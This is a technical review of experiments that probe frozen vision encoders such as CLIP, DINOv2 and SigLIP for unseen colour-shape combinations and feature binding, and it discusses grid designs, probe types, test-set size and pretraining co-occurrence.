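Two experiments with the same n and the same coverage can still differ in difficulty, depending on which cells they leave out. The cyclic rule gives every value the same number of partners, which a random draw rarely does. Of the 84 ways to leave three cells out of a three-by-three grid, only six leave every colour and shape with exactly two partners, and another six remove one colour or shape altogether. Experiments that use random draws therefore need several repetitions, particularly on small grids.

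A third option is to choose an anchor, such as the red square, and add every combination that differs from it in one concept. With c concepts of n values each, this takes 1 + c(n − 1) combinations. Ten concepts of ten values would need 91 training combinations out of 10 billion. For two concepts, the design is one full row and one full column of the grid. If features are additive, each unseen cell's features can be computed from three training cells, whereas a large cyclic grid can need dozens. But every prediction uses the red square, so they will all be inaccurate if its features deviate from additivity.

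The anchor design is also badly unbalanced for an ordinary probe. On a ten-by-ten grid, red objects fill 10 of the 19 training cells and none of the 81 test cells. A bias towards predicting "red" in ambiguous cases therefore raises training accuracy but lowers test accuracy, so the experimenter should at least weight the colours equally. The 2025 and 2026 experiments used different cells, but also different datasets and probes, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of the cells.

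When two concepts each have a natural order, the training pattern can also make them correlated. The cyclic band tends to pair small sizes with small angles and large sizes with large angles. With six sizes and six angles, the correlation between size number and angle number in the training set is 0.57 for k = 2 and 0.26 for k = 3. A checkerboard, which Kutluozen and colleagues used, also trains on half of the cells, but its correlation on this grid is only about 0.09 in absolute value. It also surrounds each unseen cell with training cells, which lets a probe succeed by interpolating between neighbours. I expect the checkerboard to be the easier test for size and angle, and to make little difference for colours and animals.

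### New combinations and unfamiliar ranges

Leaving out a value from the training data is a different test from leaving out a combination. If no training picture contains green, a probe with one output per colour can't learn when to answer "green" and will misname every green object. For a numerical property such as size or direction, however, a probe that predicts a number can extrapolate beyond the range it was trained on.

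*Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) measured interpolation and extrapolation separately for eight frozen models. The probes predicted the direction from which a camera viewed a red sphere and a blue sphere on a checkered floor in computer-drawn scenes. The renderer adjusted the camera's aim and zoom so that the spheres' centres always fell on the same two pixels. Their positions in the image therefore didn't reveal the direction, and a probe had to use cues such as perspective, shading and shadows.

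Of the 48 scenes, 33 were for training, 7 for choosing settings and 8 for testing. In the training scenes, the camera moved along six circles that passed through both objects. In the test scenes, it also moved along four ellipses. Ding measured the distance from each view on the ellipses to the nearest training camera position, in units of the gap between the two objects. Views below 0.25 counted as within coverage, and views at 0.5 or above counted as outside it. Of the 448 test views on ellipses, 200 were within coverage and 203 were outside.

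For each object, Ding averaged the patch tokens in a small square at its centre, then joined the two averages and fitted a linear probe with a ridge penalty. It predicted the cosine and sine of the viewing angle, which avoids a jump between 359° and 0°. For comparison, an MLP predicted the same angle from measurements of the spheres and their shadows, such as area and position, without any vision model. The table gives the average error in degrees, where guessing would give 90°. (MAE is an encoder that learned to fill in hidden parts of images, and Stable Diffusion 3 is an image generator.)

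| Source of the prediction | Within coverage | Outside coverage |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| CLIP | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| SigLIP | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| MAE | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 6.5 | 22.3 |
| Measured spheres and shadows | 2.4 | 63.4 |

A handful of measurements did as well as the best encoders on views within coverage, and the two differed only on views outside it. The three image generators missing from the table had errors of 6° to 8° on those outside views, so seven of the eight models extrapolated well. As with k = 1, but now in a continuous setting, several rules fit the training range equally well, so the test has to include pictures on which they disagree.

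The result depends heavily on the objects, though. With cylinders instead of spheres, DINOv2's error was 1.2° within coverage and 54.6° outside. With cubes lined up with the pair of objects, it rose from 2.3° to 69.5°. Ding's explanation is that the visible top of a cylinder or side of a cube reliably indicates direction along the training paths, but also changes with camera height. For scanned household objects, DINOv2's error rose from 10.4° to 47.5° and CLIP's from 24.5° to 56.1°. Part of the error outside coverage comes from how much of the object the probe received, since averaging over a larger square lowered it by about 20° for both encoders.

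Even this experiment doesn't completely separate a new range from a new combination. The training cameras did reach the far side of the objects, but only at short range. Every view outside coverage had a camera elevation that no training view from a similar direction had. So the direction was familiar and its pairing with elevation was new, much like a red circle after red squares and blue circles. A cleaner test would vary direction and elevation independently, and would use more than eight test scenes. (Kutluozen and colleagues test yet another kind of change, training a probe on one drawing style and testing it on another.)

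### One output per combination or one per concept

How an experimenter defines the labels can decide the result before training begins. Suppose a classifier has a separate output for every combination, including "red circle", but no red circle appears in the training data. Training then only lowers that output's score, because "red circle" is the wrong label for every training picture. The classifier will almost never predict "red circle", even if the features represent red and circle perfectly.

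In *Complexity Induction*, Abramov (2026) tested a small convolutional network on images of three shapes in four colours. The network turned each image into 64 features, and a linear layer with 12 outputs, one per combination, used them to classify the image. Abramov trained the network on ten combinations and held out two. In every run, it correctly classified more than 99% of new images of the ten familiar combinations and 0% of images of the two held-out combinations.

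Abramov then froze the features and trained a new linear layer with overlapping labels. A red triangle still counted mainly as "red triangle", but also a little as "red circle" and "blue triangle", because those names share a word with it. The extra weight depended on the number of letters in the shared word. "Red" has three letters, and the three different words in "red triangle" and "red circle" have 17 in total, so the extra weight was 3/17, or about 0.18, before Abramov rescaled the weights to sum to one. The output for "red circle" could now learn from red triangles and blue circles, and a real red circle would activate it through both its color and its shape.

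Average accuracy on held-out combinations rose from 0% to 77% for one pair of combinations and to 41% for another. The frozen features were the same, so the labels caused the 0% accuracy. Using one output per concept value avoids the problem more simply and needs only 120 outputs for 60 animals and 60 backgrounds, instead of 3,600.

The individual results varied enormously. Yellow triangles reached 84% and blue triangles 10%. Training the network's features with some deliberately wrong labels, chosen by the same letter overlap, raised blue triangles to 38%, which suggests that the features were part of the problem. When Abramov trained the whole network on overlapping labels, accuracy also ranged from below 10% to above 90% depending on the random starting weights. A study that held out one pair and ran once could have reported almost anything. (Unlike CLIP or DINO, this encoder had never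 been trained on the held-out combinations, so the percentages don't carry over to them.)

### Choosing settings on the test combinations

Training a probe involves choosing when to stop, how strongly to penalize its weights and how many hidden layers to give it. Uselis and colleagues made some of these choices using accuracy on the test combinations, so their 2025 scores are upper estimates.

Part of the increase is luck, because the best score is chosen from 300 (100 passes for each of three probe types). If the scores varied independently around the same average with a standard deviation of one point, the best would be nearly three points above the average. Successive passes give similar probes, so the real effect of chance is smaller. More seriously, accuracy on unseen combinations may peak early and then fall as the probe comes to rely on the correlation between colour and shape. Choosing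 the probe by its test accuracy finds that peak, which someone without test labels could easily miss.

New images of the training combinations make a poor validation set because they contain the same correlation as the training data. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which performance on a validation set similar to the training data did not reliably predict performance on new combinations. The paper therefore adds some of the easier test examples to the validation set. This helps with model selection, but those examples no longer count as untouched test data.

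A better solution is to divide the unseen cells. In the four-by-four cyclic grid with k = 2, the training cells are those where (i − j) mod 4 is 0 or 1. The experimenter could choose settings on the four cells where it is 2 and report accuracy on the four where it is 3. Each group would still contain every colour and shape once, but the test would cover four combinations instead of eight.

Ding chose the layer, the penalty and other settings on separate scenes along the training paths, before testing any ellipse. This is stricter, and it may understate how well a better-chosen probe could do outside coverage. Ding's scores measure how well a probe does when nobody can check it on the new cases, while scores from the other approach measure how well some probe in a given set can do.

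### How many examples a comparison needs

Encoders often differ by only a few points, and small test sets can't reliably detect such differences. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem for language encoders by repeatedly drawing test examples and checking how often McNemar's test found a difference between two probes. McNemar's test uses only the examples that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. The paper counted a test set as large enough if the test found the difference at least 80% of the time.

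On recognizing verb tense, 4,096 test examples were enough to distinguish the language model BERT from GloVe, an older set of word vectors, but 1,024 were not. Their accuracies differed by roughly one to five points, depending on the sample. BERT and a deliberately damaged copy differed by about 13 points, and 256 examples were enough to distinguish them. On detecting swapped words, a linear probe and a small MLP differed by one or two points, and even 16,384 examples were too few to distinguish them.

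Zhu and colleagues also give a formula for the number of training examples, but it is based on a counting error. They count 2³² × 769 possible probes when each of a probe's 769 weights can take 2³² values, but the correct number is (2³²)⁷⁶⁹. Correcting the error makes the recommended training sets about 350 times larger, which would be far too cautious. The test-set sizes above come from simulation and don't depend on the formula.

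The number of test images overstates how precisely accuracy on unseen combinations is measured. At the highest coverage on FunnySprites, the test contains only 14 combinations, however many images each one has. If accuracy varies between combinations with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 14 of them has a standard error of about 5 points. Abramov's results, which range from 10% to 84%, suggest that such variation is possible. DINOv2's three-point lead over the DINO ResNet-50 at that coverage could therefore be due to which 14 combinations were left out, although testing both encoders on the same ones cancels some of the noise.

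Error bars should come from resampling whole combinations instead of single images, just as Ding resampled whole scenes. It would also help to hold out a different diagonal in each run. Fourteen runs would test each of the 196 combinations exactly once, and retraining a probe on stored features takes little compute.

### Before comparing two papers' scores

An accuracy of 80% on unseen combinations is hard to interpret without n, because guessing gives 33% with three values and 7% with fourteen. The reader also needs k, the rule for choosing cells, and the number of held-out combinations. With more than two concepts, the reader must also know whether any pair of values was absent from training or only the full combination was new. The table compares the studies on three further points that abstracts rarely mention.

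| Study | What is new in the test | What the probe predicts | How the settings were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uselis and colleagues, 2025 | pairs of values, cyclic pattern | one value per concept | accuracy on the test combinations |
| Uselis and colleagues, 2026 | mixtures of four to seven values, random | one value per concept | best result from two learning rates |
| Kutluozen and colleagues | pairs of values, checkerboard | a number per property | cross-validation on training images |
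| Ding | camera positions far from the training paths | cosine and sine of an angle | separate scenes on the training paths |
| Abramov | two of twelve pairs | one of twelve combinations | lowest training loss |

Finally, the reader needs the decodability for the same kind of probe. If the probe scores 80% on unseen combinations, their novelty lowers accuracy by only 2 points when decodability is 82%, but by 20 points when it is 100%.

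## Scenes with several objects

A probe can correctly predict every colour and every shape in a picture of two objects but fail to predict which colour goes with which shape.

Compare a red square next to a blue circle with a blue square next to a red circle. Both pictures contain red, blue, a square and a circle. If an encoder represents a scene by adding up one vector per property, both pictures get the features

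u(red) + u(square) + u(blue) + u(circle).

No probe, however large, can distinguish two pictures with identical features. The sum leaves out *binding*, the information about which properties belong to the same object.

### Why additive features lose the pairing

Suppose the features of a scene are the sum of the features of its objects. In the earlier rectangle, the red square and blue circle add up to (1, 1) + (5, 4) = (6, 5), and the blue square and red circle to (1, 4) + (5, 1), which is also (6, 5). The difference between the two scenes is

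z(red, square) + z(blue, circle) − z(blue, square) − z(red, circle),

which is zero whenever the features are additive. So the equation that lets a probe work out the red circle from the other three cells also makes the two scenes indistinguishable.

Moving red circles to (5, 3) separates the scenes, since the second one moves to (6, 7). But a colour probe trained without red circles then classifies them as blue, as before. A smaller change is to keep the rectangle and add a third feature, equal to 0.5 for red squares and blue circles and −0.5 for the other two combinations. This feature adds up to 1 in one scene and −1 in the other. Maximum-margin probes trained without red circles still classify both their colour and shape correctly, because the deviation from additivity is small. An encoder can therefore support both binding and recombination, but it needs something beyond a sum of property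 vectors to do so.

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) calls overlapping codes like the rectangle "compositional" and codes with a separate representation for each combination "conjunctive". It traces binding errors in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, to interference between compositional codes. The earlier encoder with one output per combination is fully conjunctive, so its outputs would distinguish the two scenes but give a probe no basis for classifying unseen combinations.

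### Two objects in CLIP

CLIP is known to fail at binding when it matches pictures with captions. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) had it choose between a correct caption and one with the two objects' attributes swapped, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIP was right 56% of the time on CLEVR, a dataset of simple 3D shapes, and 50% on PUG:SPARE, which has photorealistic animals.

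They then left out the captions and trained one linear probe per object on the image features. The cube probe, for example, predicted the colour of the cube in a scene with two objects. These probes reached 96% on CLEVR and 95% on PUG:SPARE.

With eight colours, random guessing gives 12.5%, but that baseline is too low, because a probe could be right about half the time by detecting the two colours present and guessing which was the cube's. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore also trained an encoder to list the colours in a scene without tying them to objects, and linear probes on its features reached 66%. CLIP's 96% is far higher, so its image features do carry binding information in these scenes. The captions fail because the text and image features don't represent the pairing in matching ways. A linear transformation of the text features, trained with swapped captions as wrong answers,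 improved the matching.

According to the paper, each attribute-object pair occurs in only one of the training, validation and test sets, which would make this a test on unseen combinations. That can't be literally true of these probes. If red cubes appeared only in the test set, the cube probe would never have trained on the answer "red" and would almost never give it. More probably, each set has its own pairings of whole objects, such as a red cube with a blue sphere. The probes would then have trained on red cubes, but paired with different objects.

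### Eighteen objects in DINOv2

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, used much harder scenes. Each picture uses six of eight colours and six of eight shapes, and contains 18 of the 36 objects that can be made by combining them. The encoder is the large version of DINOv2. For each of the 64 possible objects, a separate probe predicts whether that object is in the picture.

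Because 46 of the 64 objects are always absent, answering "no" every time is 71.9% accurate. Huang and colleagues therefore report *error reduction*,

(accuracy − 71.9%) / (100% − 71.9%),

which is 0% for always answering "no" and 100% for a perfect probe. An error reduction of 63% corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%.

They compared four probes. The first is linear. The quadratic probe takes a weighted sum of products of pairs of features, and the deep probe is a network with four layers of 1,024 units. These three use the summary token. The fourth, an attention probe, uses the patch tokens. It compares each patch token s_i with a query vector q and averages the tokens with weights

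a_i = exp(q·s_i) / Σⱼ exp(q·s_j),

so a token that matches the query counts for much more than the others. A quadratic probe then reads the average.

| Features | Probe | Error reduction | Binding information beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | linear | 37.4% | 0.8% |
| Summary token | quadratic | 63.0% | 37.9% |
| Summary token | deep | 64.4% | 42.4% |
| Patch tokens | attention | 96.8% | 94.1% |

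The last column is the paper's main measure. Write O for the full list of objects in a scene, F for the list of colours and shapes present, and Z for the encoder's output. ("Features" in the column heading means F.) Binding information beyond features is

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z),

or what the output reveals about the objects minus what it reveals about the colours and shapes alone. In the test set, the objects carry 39.9 bits of uncertainty. Knowing which colours and shapes are present removes 7.0 bits and leaves 32.9. The quadratic probe's loss shows that 22.0 of the 39.9 bits remain unresolved, so it has extracted 17.9 bits. Of these, 5.4 concern only which colours and shapes are present. The remaining 12.5 bits are 37.9% of 32.9.

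The linear probe's 0.8% is a little unfair because Huang and colleagues subtract the same 5.4 bits from all three probes on the summary token, but a linear probe recovers only 2.6 bits about the colours and shapes. Subtracting 2.6 bits instead would give about 9%, which is still far below the other probes.

Each probe also receives the correct answers for all objects earlier in the list. This makes it valid to add up the 64 losses even though the answers depend on each other (for example, there are always 18 objects). But some of the accuracy then comes from the earlier answers rather than the image. Without them, the quadratic probe's error reduction falls from 63.0% to 50.9%.

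### Why the probe and the tokens matter so much

A linear probe for red squares adds the evidence for red to the evidence for squares, so a lot of red can make up for having no squares. A quadratic probe can multiply the two, which keeps the score low if either is missing. The deep probe has about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic one but adds only 1.4 points of error reduction, so most of what these probes can find in the summary token is in products of pairs of features.

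Moving to the patch tokens helps for a different reason. A patch in the middle of a red square mostly describes one object, so selecting that patch reduces the task to the single-object case. Location mostly determines which properties are bound to which object. Huang and colleagues found that when the object was present, the largest attention weight nearly always fell on it.

The patch tokens have almost no advantage over the summary token when the probes only have to report which colours and shapes are present. On that task, the attention probe reduces error by 91.6% and the deep probe on the summary token reduces it by 91.2%. The gap is large only when the probes have to report whole objects.

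However, the summary token's 42.4% may not reflect binding in the sense of the two-scene example. The measure removes what can be inferred from which colours and shapes are present, but not what can be inferred from how many objects have each. For example, if five of the six possible red objects are in the picture, a red square is probably one of them. By a rough calculation, knowing the exact number of objects of each colour and each shape would resolve about 21 of the 32.9 bits, or a little over 60%. A plain sum of property vectors can contain all of these counts but still can't distinguish a red square and blue circle from a blue square and red circle.

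Counts alone could therefore explain the summary token's score. They could also explain why quadratic probes succeed, since the number of red objects times the number of squares is a reasonable guide to whether a red square is present. The 94.1% on patch tokens is too high for counts to explain. Huang and colleagues do check a cruder guess, which ignores counts and assumes every colour present is combined with every shape present, and find it no better than always answering "no".

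"Probing Frozen Vision Models for Compositional Concepts on Unseen Combinations" also tests other encoders and images, joining the summary token to the average of the patch tokens. On scenes with seven colours and seven shapes, binding information beyond features was 41.8% for DINOv2, 47.7% for CLIP and 56.4% for a higher-resolution version of CLIP. In CLEVR scenes, DINOv2's score fell from 58.7% to 45.0% when the camera was lowered so that objects hid more of each other.

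### Familiar objects in new company

All 64 objects appear in the training pictures, and each has its own probe. The red-square probe, for example, was trained on thousands of pictures containing a red square. The test scenes are new in that they never use the same selection of six colours and six shapes as a training picture, and almost certainly never the same set of 18 objects. A high score therefore shows that the red-square probe can find a red square among new neighbours, which is easier than recognizing a pairing of colour and shape that never occurred in training.

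One of the probes comes closer to recombination. Huang and colleagues built a quadratic probe in which objects share weights:

score(red square) = (U_red x)·(V_square x) + b,

where x is the summary token joined to the earlier answers. All red objects use the same matrix U_red, all squares use the same V_square, and only the offset b belongs to the red square alone. This probe has a sixth of the parameters of the ordinary quadratic one, but its error reduction is only about five points lower, at 57.7%. Its total loss is 2.4 bits higher. So the probes for different red objects need mostly the same information about red.

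Shared weights also let a probe score an object that never appeared in training, such as a red square. Red circles and red triangles would train U_red, blue squares and green squares would train V_square, and a common offset could replace b. Huang and colleagues didn't run this test, because they trained the probe on all 64 objects. Their experiment would test unseen combinations if every training scene left out the same eight colour-shape pairs, with each colour and each shape missing one partner. An attention probe with shared weights would be the most interesting one to test, because the patch tokens reveal much more.

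### A small target in a crowd

If global features mostly record counts, a probe that uses them should fail when two objects swap properties, because the counts stay the same. Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) tested this on a frozen SigLIP encoder in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*.

Each picture contains one target among 10 to 50 distractors of the same size. The target is a red, yellow or purple circle or upright triangle, so there are six possible labels. Some distractors share its colour and others its shape, but only the target combines one of the three colours with one of the two shapes. For each test picture, Michalkiewicz and colleagues created up to five altered copies by swapping colours or shapes between the target and other objects. This changes the correct label but keeps the number of objects of each colour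 and shape the same. A probe scores only if it labels both the original and the altered picture correctly. Random guessing does this 2.8% of the time.

The paper compares four ways of getting one vector from the encoder, each followed by a small MLP probe. The first two, the summary vector and the average of the 729 patch tokens, are the usual ones. The third, a *foveated* readout (named after the fovea, the part of the eye with the sharpest vision), is an attention-weighted average that uses one query for all pictures, learned only from the labels. The fourth averages the patches where the target is. It serves as an upper limit because it requires knowing the target's location in advance.

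| Readout | Both pictures correct |
|---|---|
| Summary vector | 3.2% |
| Average of patch tokens | 3.5% |
| Foveated | 93.5% |
| Patches at the target's true location | 99.3% |

All four were at least 99.6% accurate when the target appeared alone, so single-object accuracy gave no warning of this failure.

The average of the patch tokens did far better on individual crowded pictures than on pairs. Its accuracy was 66% with 10 to 19 distractors and 45% with 40 or more, compared with 17% for guessing. A probe that uses only the overall counts of colours and shapes could produce both results. It can often guess the label, but it must give the same answer before and after a swap, so it can't be right both times. The effects of the distractors also support this explanation. Going from one to three distractors with the target's shape raised accuracy by 28 points, while adding distractors with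 the other target shape lowered it by 25.

Averaging also dilutes the target. If a swap changes only M of the N patch tokens, the average moves by M/N of their mean change. The target touches at most about nine of the 729 patches, so M/N is around 1%, while changes to the other objects affect most of the picture. Michalkiewicz and colleagues found that the average varied 7 to 15 times as much when they altered irrelevant objects as when they altered the target. This ratio was about 0.3 for the foveated readout.

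Part of the failure in crowded scenes comes from dilution, since a small object barely affects a global vector. A version with only black objects shows that dilution lowers accuracy even without a binding problem. The probe had to classify the one target shape as a circle or a triangle, so there were no colours to match. It got 58.9% of pairs right using the average of the patch tokens and 93.7% using the foveated readout, compared with 25% for guessing.

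CLIP and SigLIP 2 gave similar results. With CLIP, a linear probe on the foveated readout got 99.1% of pairs right, while no probe on the summary vector exceeded 8.7%. Choosing the right patches thus mattered far more than using a more flexible probe. Linear probes on CLIP's global image features did reach 96% in two-object CLEVR scenes, where each object filled a good part of the picture. The number and size of the objects in a scene strongly affect whether a summary vector supports binding.

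Photographs were much harder. The test used pairs of questions about the same picture, such as the colour of the upper animal and the colour of the lower one. The encoder's text network turned each question into a query for the patch tokens. The foveated readout answered both questions correctly in 17.0% of pairs, compared with about 4% for the global vectors and 2.3% for a probe given only the question. Even a probe given the object's true location reached only 33.0%, partly because the colour labels are noisy and many objects have several colours.

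All six combinations of colour and shape occur in the training pictures, so this study, like the one on DINOv2, tests binding but not on new pairs.

### Binding in pairs that are new

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, did examine new pairs. They first showed that a scene's features are roughly a sum of one vector per object. They estimated the vector for a red cube, for example, by averaging the features of all scenes with a red cube. On PUG:SPARE, sums of object vectors explained 84% of the variance in CLIP's image features, while sums of property vectors explained 71%. Both figures allow a different vector for each position in the scene. The 13-point difference could come from information that a plain sum of properties lacks, like the third feature added to the rectangle.

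Subtracting the property vectors from CLIP's features reduced the accuracy of newly trained linear probes from 94% to 5% on properties, but only from 96% to 85% on whole objects. The features must therefore represent objects partly in a form that isn't a sum of properties. An untrained network behaved similarly, with object accuracy falling from 71% to 66%, so much of this binding information doesn't depend on pretraining.

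Objects that share a property interfere with each other. In CLEVR scenes whose objects had nothing in common, replacing one object's vector with another's brought CLIP's features closest to those of the intended new scene every time. When objects shared a colour or a shape, this happened only 38% of the time.

Uselis and colleagues tested new pairs indirectly. They trained an MLP to predict the encoder's features for a scene from a list of its objects' properties, rather than training a probe on some objects and testing it on others. The training scenes contained between 10% and 90% of the possible objects, and the test scenes contained only the others. If the encoder combines red with square in the same way as it combines other colours with other shapes, the MLP should be able to predict the features of a scene with a red square even if no training scene contained one. The researchers then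 applied linear probes trained on real features to the predicted ones. A scene counts as correct for objects only if both of its objects score higher than every absent object.

| Encoder | Properties correct | Objects correct |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images | 97% | 17% |
| DINOv2, images | 100% | 10% |
| CLIP, text | 100% | 21% |

These are the best results over all MLP sizes and training shares. Two methods based on decision trees did no better on objects. The MLP could therefore predict from the familiar pairs which properties a new scene's features would show, but rarely how they were paired. Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP's rule for turning properties into objects is complicated and doesn't carry over to unseen combinations. They suggest this is also why its image and text features don't match on pairings.

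The MLP might have had too few examples to find the rule, since the CLEVR scenes have only 24 possible objects and PUG:SPARE has 96. But the results were almost as bad in the text experiment, which had 400 possible objects. A probe on the real features of an unseen red square might also do better than these numbers suggest, because the features may follow a pattern that the MLP failed to learn. The result is good evidence against a *simple* rule in the summary vector, but it is not evidence about the patch tokens.

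### Models that do learn to bind new pairs

The same paper shows that a single vector per scene can, in principle, support binding for new pairs. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of transformers from scratch with a matching loss like CLIP's. In each pair, one transformer encoded scenes of up to two objects and the other encoded descriptions of a property or an object. The test scenes contained only objects missing from training, and the model had to rank the true objects above those formed by swapping their properties.

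With 400 possible objects, the models were reliable once training covered about 50% of them. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough, though that smaller share still meant more objects, at least 750 compared with about 200. In the largest setting, with 125,000 objects, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as coverage went from 30% to 40%. Researchers who stopped at 30% in that setting would have concluded that such models can't bind new pairs at all.

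These scenes were lists of symbols with markers for where each object began and ended, so the input already specified the pairing and the model only had to preserve it in one vector. A repeat with real pixels, where each object was a coloured square with a coloured border, gave similar results, even with noise and overlapping objects.

The successful models' features were best described as a sum of property vectors plus the entry-by-entry product of a second set of property vectors. The third feature in the rectangle example works this way. If red and square have the value 1, and blue and circle have the value −1, half the product is 0.5 for red squares and blue circles and −0.5 for blue squares and red circles, as required. Because red and circle each have their own value, the product for a red circle can be computed even if the training data contained no red circles. A conjunctive code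 made from reusable parts can therefore support both binding and recombination.

Among about 500 models trained with different settings, the ones this formula described well were also the ones that recognized new objects. When Uselis and colleagues fitted the formula to CLIP and DINOv2, it recovered the properties but almost none of the unseen objects.

### One vector per object

An encoder could also avoid the problem by giving each object its own vector. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan et al., 2026) compares DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 with versions that do this, called DINOSAURv2 and SigLIPSAUR2. These versions use Slot Attention, which starts with seven vectors called slots. The slots compete for the patch tokens over several rounds until each slot ideally describes one object or the background. Slot Attention is trained so that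 a decoder can reconstruct the frozen encoder's patch tokens from the slots.

Kapl and colleagues tested image features with questions about computer-drawn scenes of three to six objects. Objects in CLEVRTex, one of the three datasets, have eight shapes, three sizes and eight materials, which makes 192 combinations. The researchers held out 20% of the combinations for testing and trained on 80%, 40% or 20% of the total. A transformer with two or five layers, much larger than an ordinary probe, received the question and the image features. Each cell gives the transformer's accuracy on CLEVRTex scenes made of held-out combinations, first with two layers and then with five.

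| Input besides the question | 80% in training | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.1 / 42.0 | 41.5 / 41.8 | 41.6 / 41.4 |
| DINOv2 | 69.5 / 85.4 | 58.8 / 70.3 | 50.0 / 55.4 |
| DINOSAURv2 | 76.5 / 82.5 | 71.2 / 73.3 | 55.6 / 55.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 74.1 / 88.0 | 65.6 / 76.7 | 51.4 / 58.4 |
| SigLIPSAUR2 | 83.4 / 86.9 | 75.4 / 76.9 | 58.4 / 59.3 |
| True list of objects | 94.6 / 99.2 | 89.0 / 97.5 | 70.2 / 76.2 |

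With the two-layer transformer, slots improved results for both encoders by 6 to 12 points at every coverage level. With five layers, the original patch tokens were slightly better than slots at 80% coverage and about equal at 20%. This fits the attention results on DINOv2. The patch tokens already encode the objects, and a large enough readout can learn to find them, while a smaller readout benefits from having them already separated into slots. Slots also need less computation, since the transformer processes seven vectors instead of roughly 200. On the other two datasets, the differences were smaller, mostly under four points.

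The slots' advantage could come partly from extra training on similar pictures, because Kapl and colleagues trained the slots on images from each version of each dataset but did not train DINOv2 or SigLIP 2 on them. They controlled for the number of vectors by compressing the patch tokens to seven with an attention layer, which usually lowered accuracy. But they trained this layer only on the questions, so the control does not rule out an effect of the extra training. Using only seven slots, however, slightly lowered the slots' accuracy. With 11 slots and the five-layer transformer, DINOSAURv2 reached 85.7% at 80% coverage, level with DINOv2.

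The three training shares also differ in what is new at test time. If the training combinations were drawn at random, a held-out object's shape and material would appear together in training at another size about 96% of the time at 80% coverage, but only about 36% of the time at 20%. The test therefore mostly covers new triples made of familiar pairs at 80% coverage, and mostly new pairs at 20%. In MOVi-C, a dataset with 36 shapes and three sizes, a 20% share is only about 22 combinations of shape and size, so at least 14 shapes are missing from training and may still appear in the test.

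In the last row of the table, the five-layer transformer reads a true list of objects, with every property separate and correctly bound. Its accuracy on held-out combinations still falls from 99.2% to 76.2% as training coverage shrinks. Since no encoder is involved, that loss is due to the readout and its training data. It doesn't fully explain the results with DINOv2, though, because the gap between answering from the question alone and answering from the true list is 76% closed by DINOv2 at 80% coverage but only 40% closed at 20% coverage.

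## Unseen by the probe or unseen by the encoder

Red circles may be missing from a probe's training set, but they were almost certainly in the 400 million web images used to train CLIP. If the probe classifies them correctly, that could support a claim of either *readout transfer* or *encoder generalization*. Readout transfer means that a rule for "red" fitted to some shapes also works on others. Encoder generalization means that the encoder produces useful features for combinations missing from its own training data.

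The earlier rectangle of additive features shows why a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the encoder trained on a combination. Red circles are at (5, 1), where the colour probe classifies them with 100% accuracy. The encoder might have put them there without training on any, because it computes colour and shape separately. Or it might have needed to train on thousands of red circles, and would otherwise have put them at (5, 3), where the same probe would classify them as blue.

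Readout transfer is enough for someone who wants to label a few combinations and recognize the rest with a probe on a frozen encoder. Encoder generalization matters for pictures that are rare everywhere, including on the web. The probe results on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO are evidence about readout transfer only. Xu, Niethammer and Raffel's encoders and Abramov's small network were tested on combinations missing from their own training, but none of them was a web-trained encoder.

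To test encoder generalization in a web-trained model, researchers need to know what its pretraining data contained. OpenAI has not released the data for the original CLIP (Qu and Xie, 2025, *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*), so researchers often study CLIP models trained on public collections such as LAION-400M.

### Counting pairs in LAION-400M

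Uselis and colleagues drew a grid of nouns and adjectives from LAION-400M that marks each pair only as present or absent. Most of the grid is empty. A filled cell could stand for one caption or 100,000, so the grid can't show how often a pair appeared in a model's training data.

Pictures can also show a combination that no caption names. A photograph of a tiny seat captioned "dollhouse, 1920s" leaves the cell empty, but an encoder trained on it has still processed a tiny seat. This matters most for DINO, which learns without captions. Caption counts are a better guide for CLIP, because its training rewards only what helps match pictures with text.

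Qu and Xie replaced the yes-or-no grid with a graded measure. They kept the 21,718 words that occur more than 10,000 times in LAION-400M's captions, which form about 236 million possible pairs. For each pair they computed the *pointwise mutual information*,

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

where p(a, b) is how often the two words share a caption. If "dog" and "beach" each occur in one caption in a thousand, chance alone would put them together in one caption in a million. If they actually share ten captions in a million, the PMI is log 10. Dividing by the frequencies of the single words matters because rare pairs often consist of rare words, and CLIP is worse at rare words anyway.

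### Does the frequency of a pair predict accuracy?

Qu and Xie chose 200,000 pairs with a wide range of PMI, each combining an ImageNet class with another visual concept. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and an image generator made a picture from the caption. One picture shows a blueberry muffin on a marksman's rifle. Qu and Xie then tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could identify the ImageNet class in each picture, with text vectors as the classifier.

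Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. Each pair has only one picture, which CLIP gets either right or wrong, so this correlation presumably uses accuracy averaged over groups of pictures, and PMI may still be a poor predictor for single pictures. The gap was only slightly smaller for the largest of four models (13.4 points) than for the smallest (14.8 points).

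The image generator was also trained on existing pictures, so it may draw unusual pairs badly. Qu and Xie therefore pasted small pictures of a second object into real ImageNet photographs. The gap was still 10 points, although the correlation fell to 0.75. Because the main object comes from a real photograph, a bad drawing of it can't explain this gap. CLIP seems to recognize an object more easily when it appears with things it is often pictured with.

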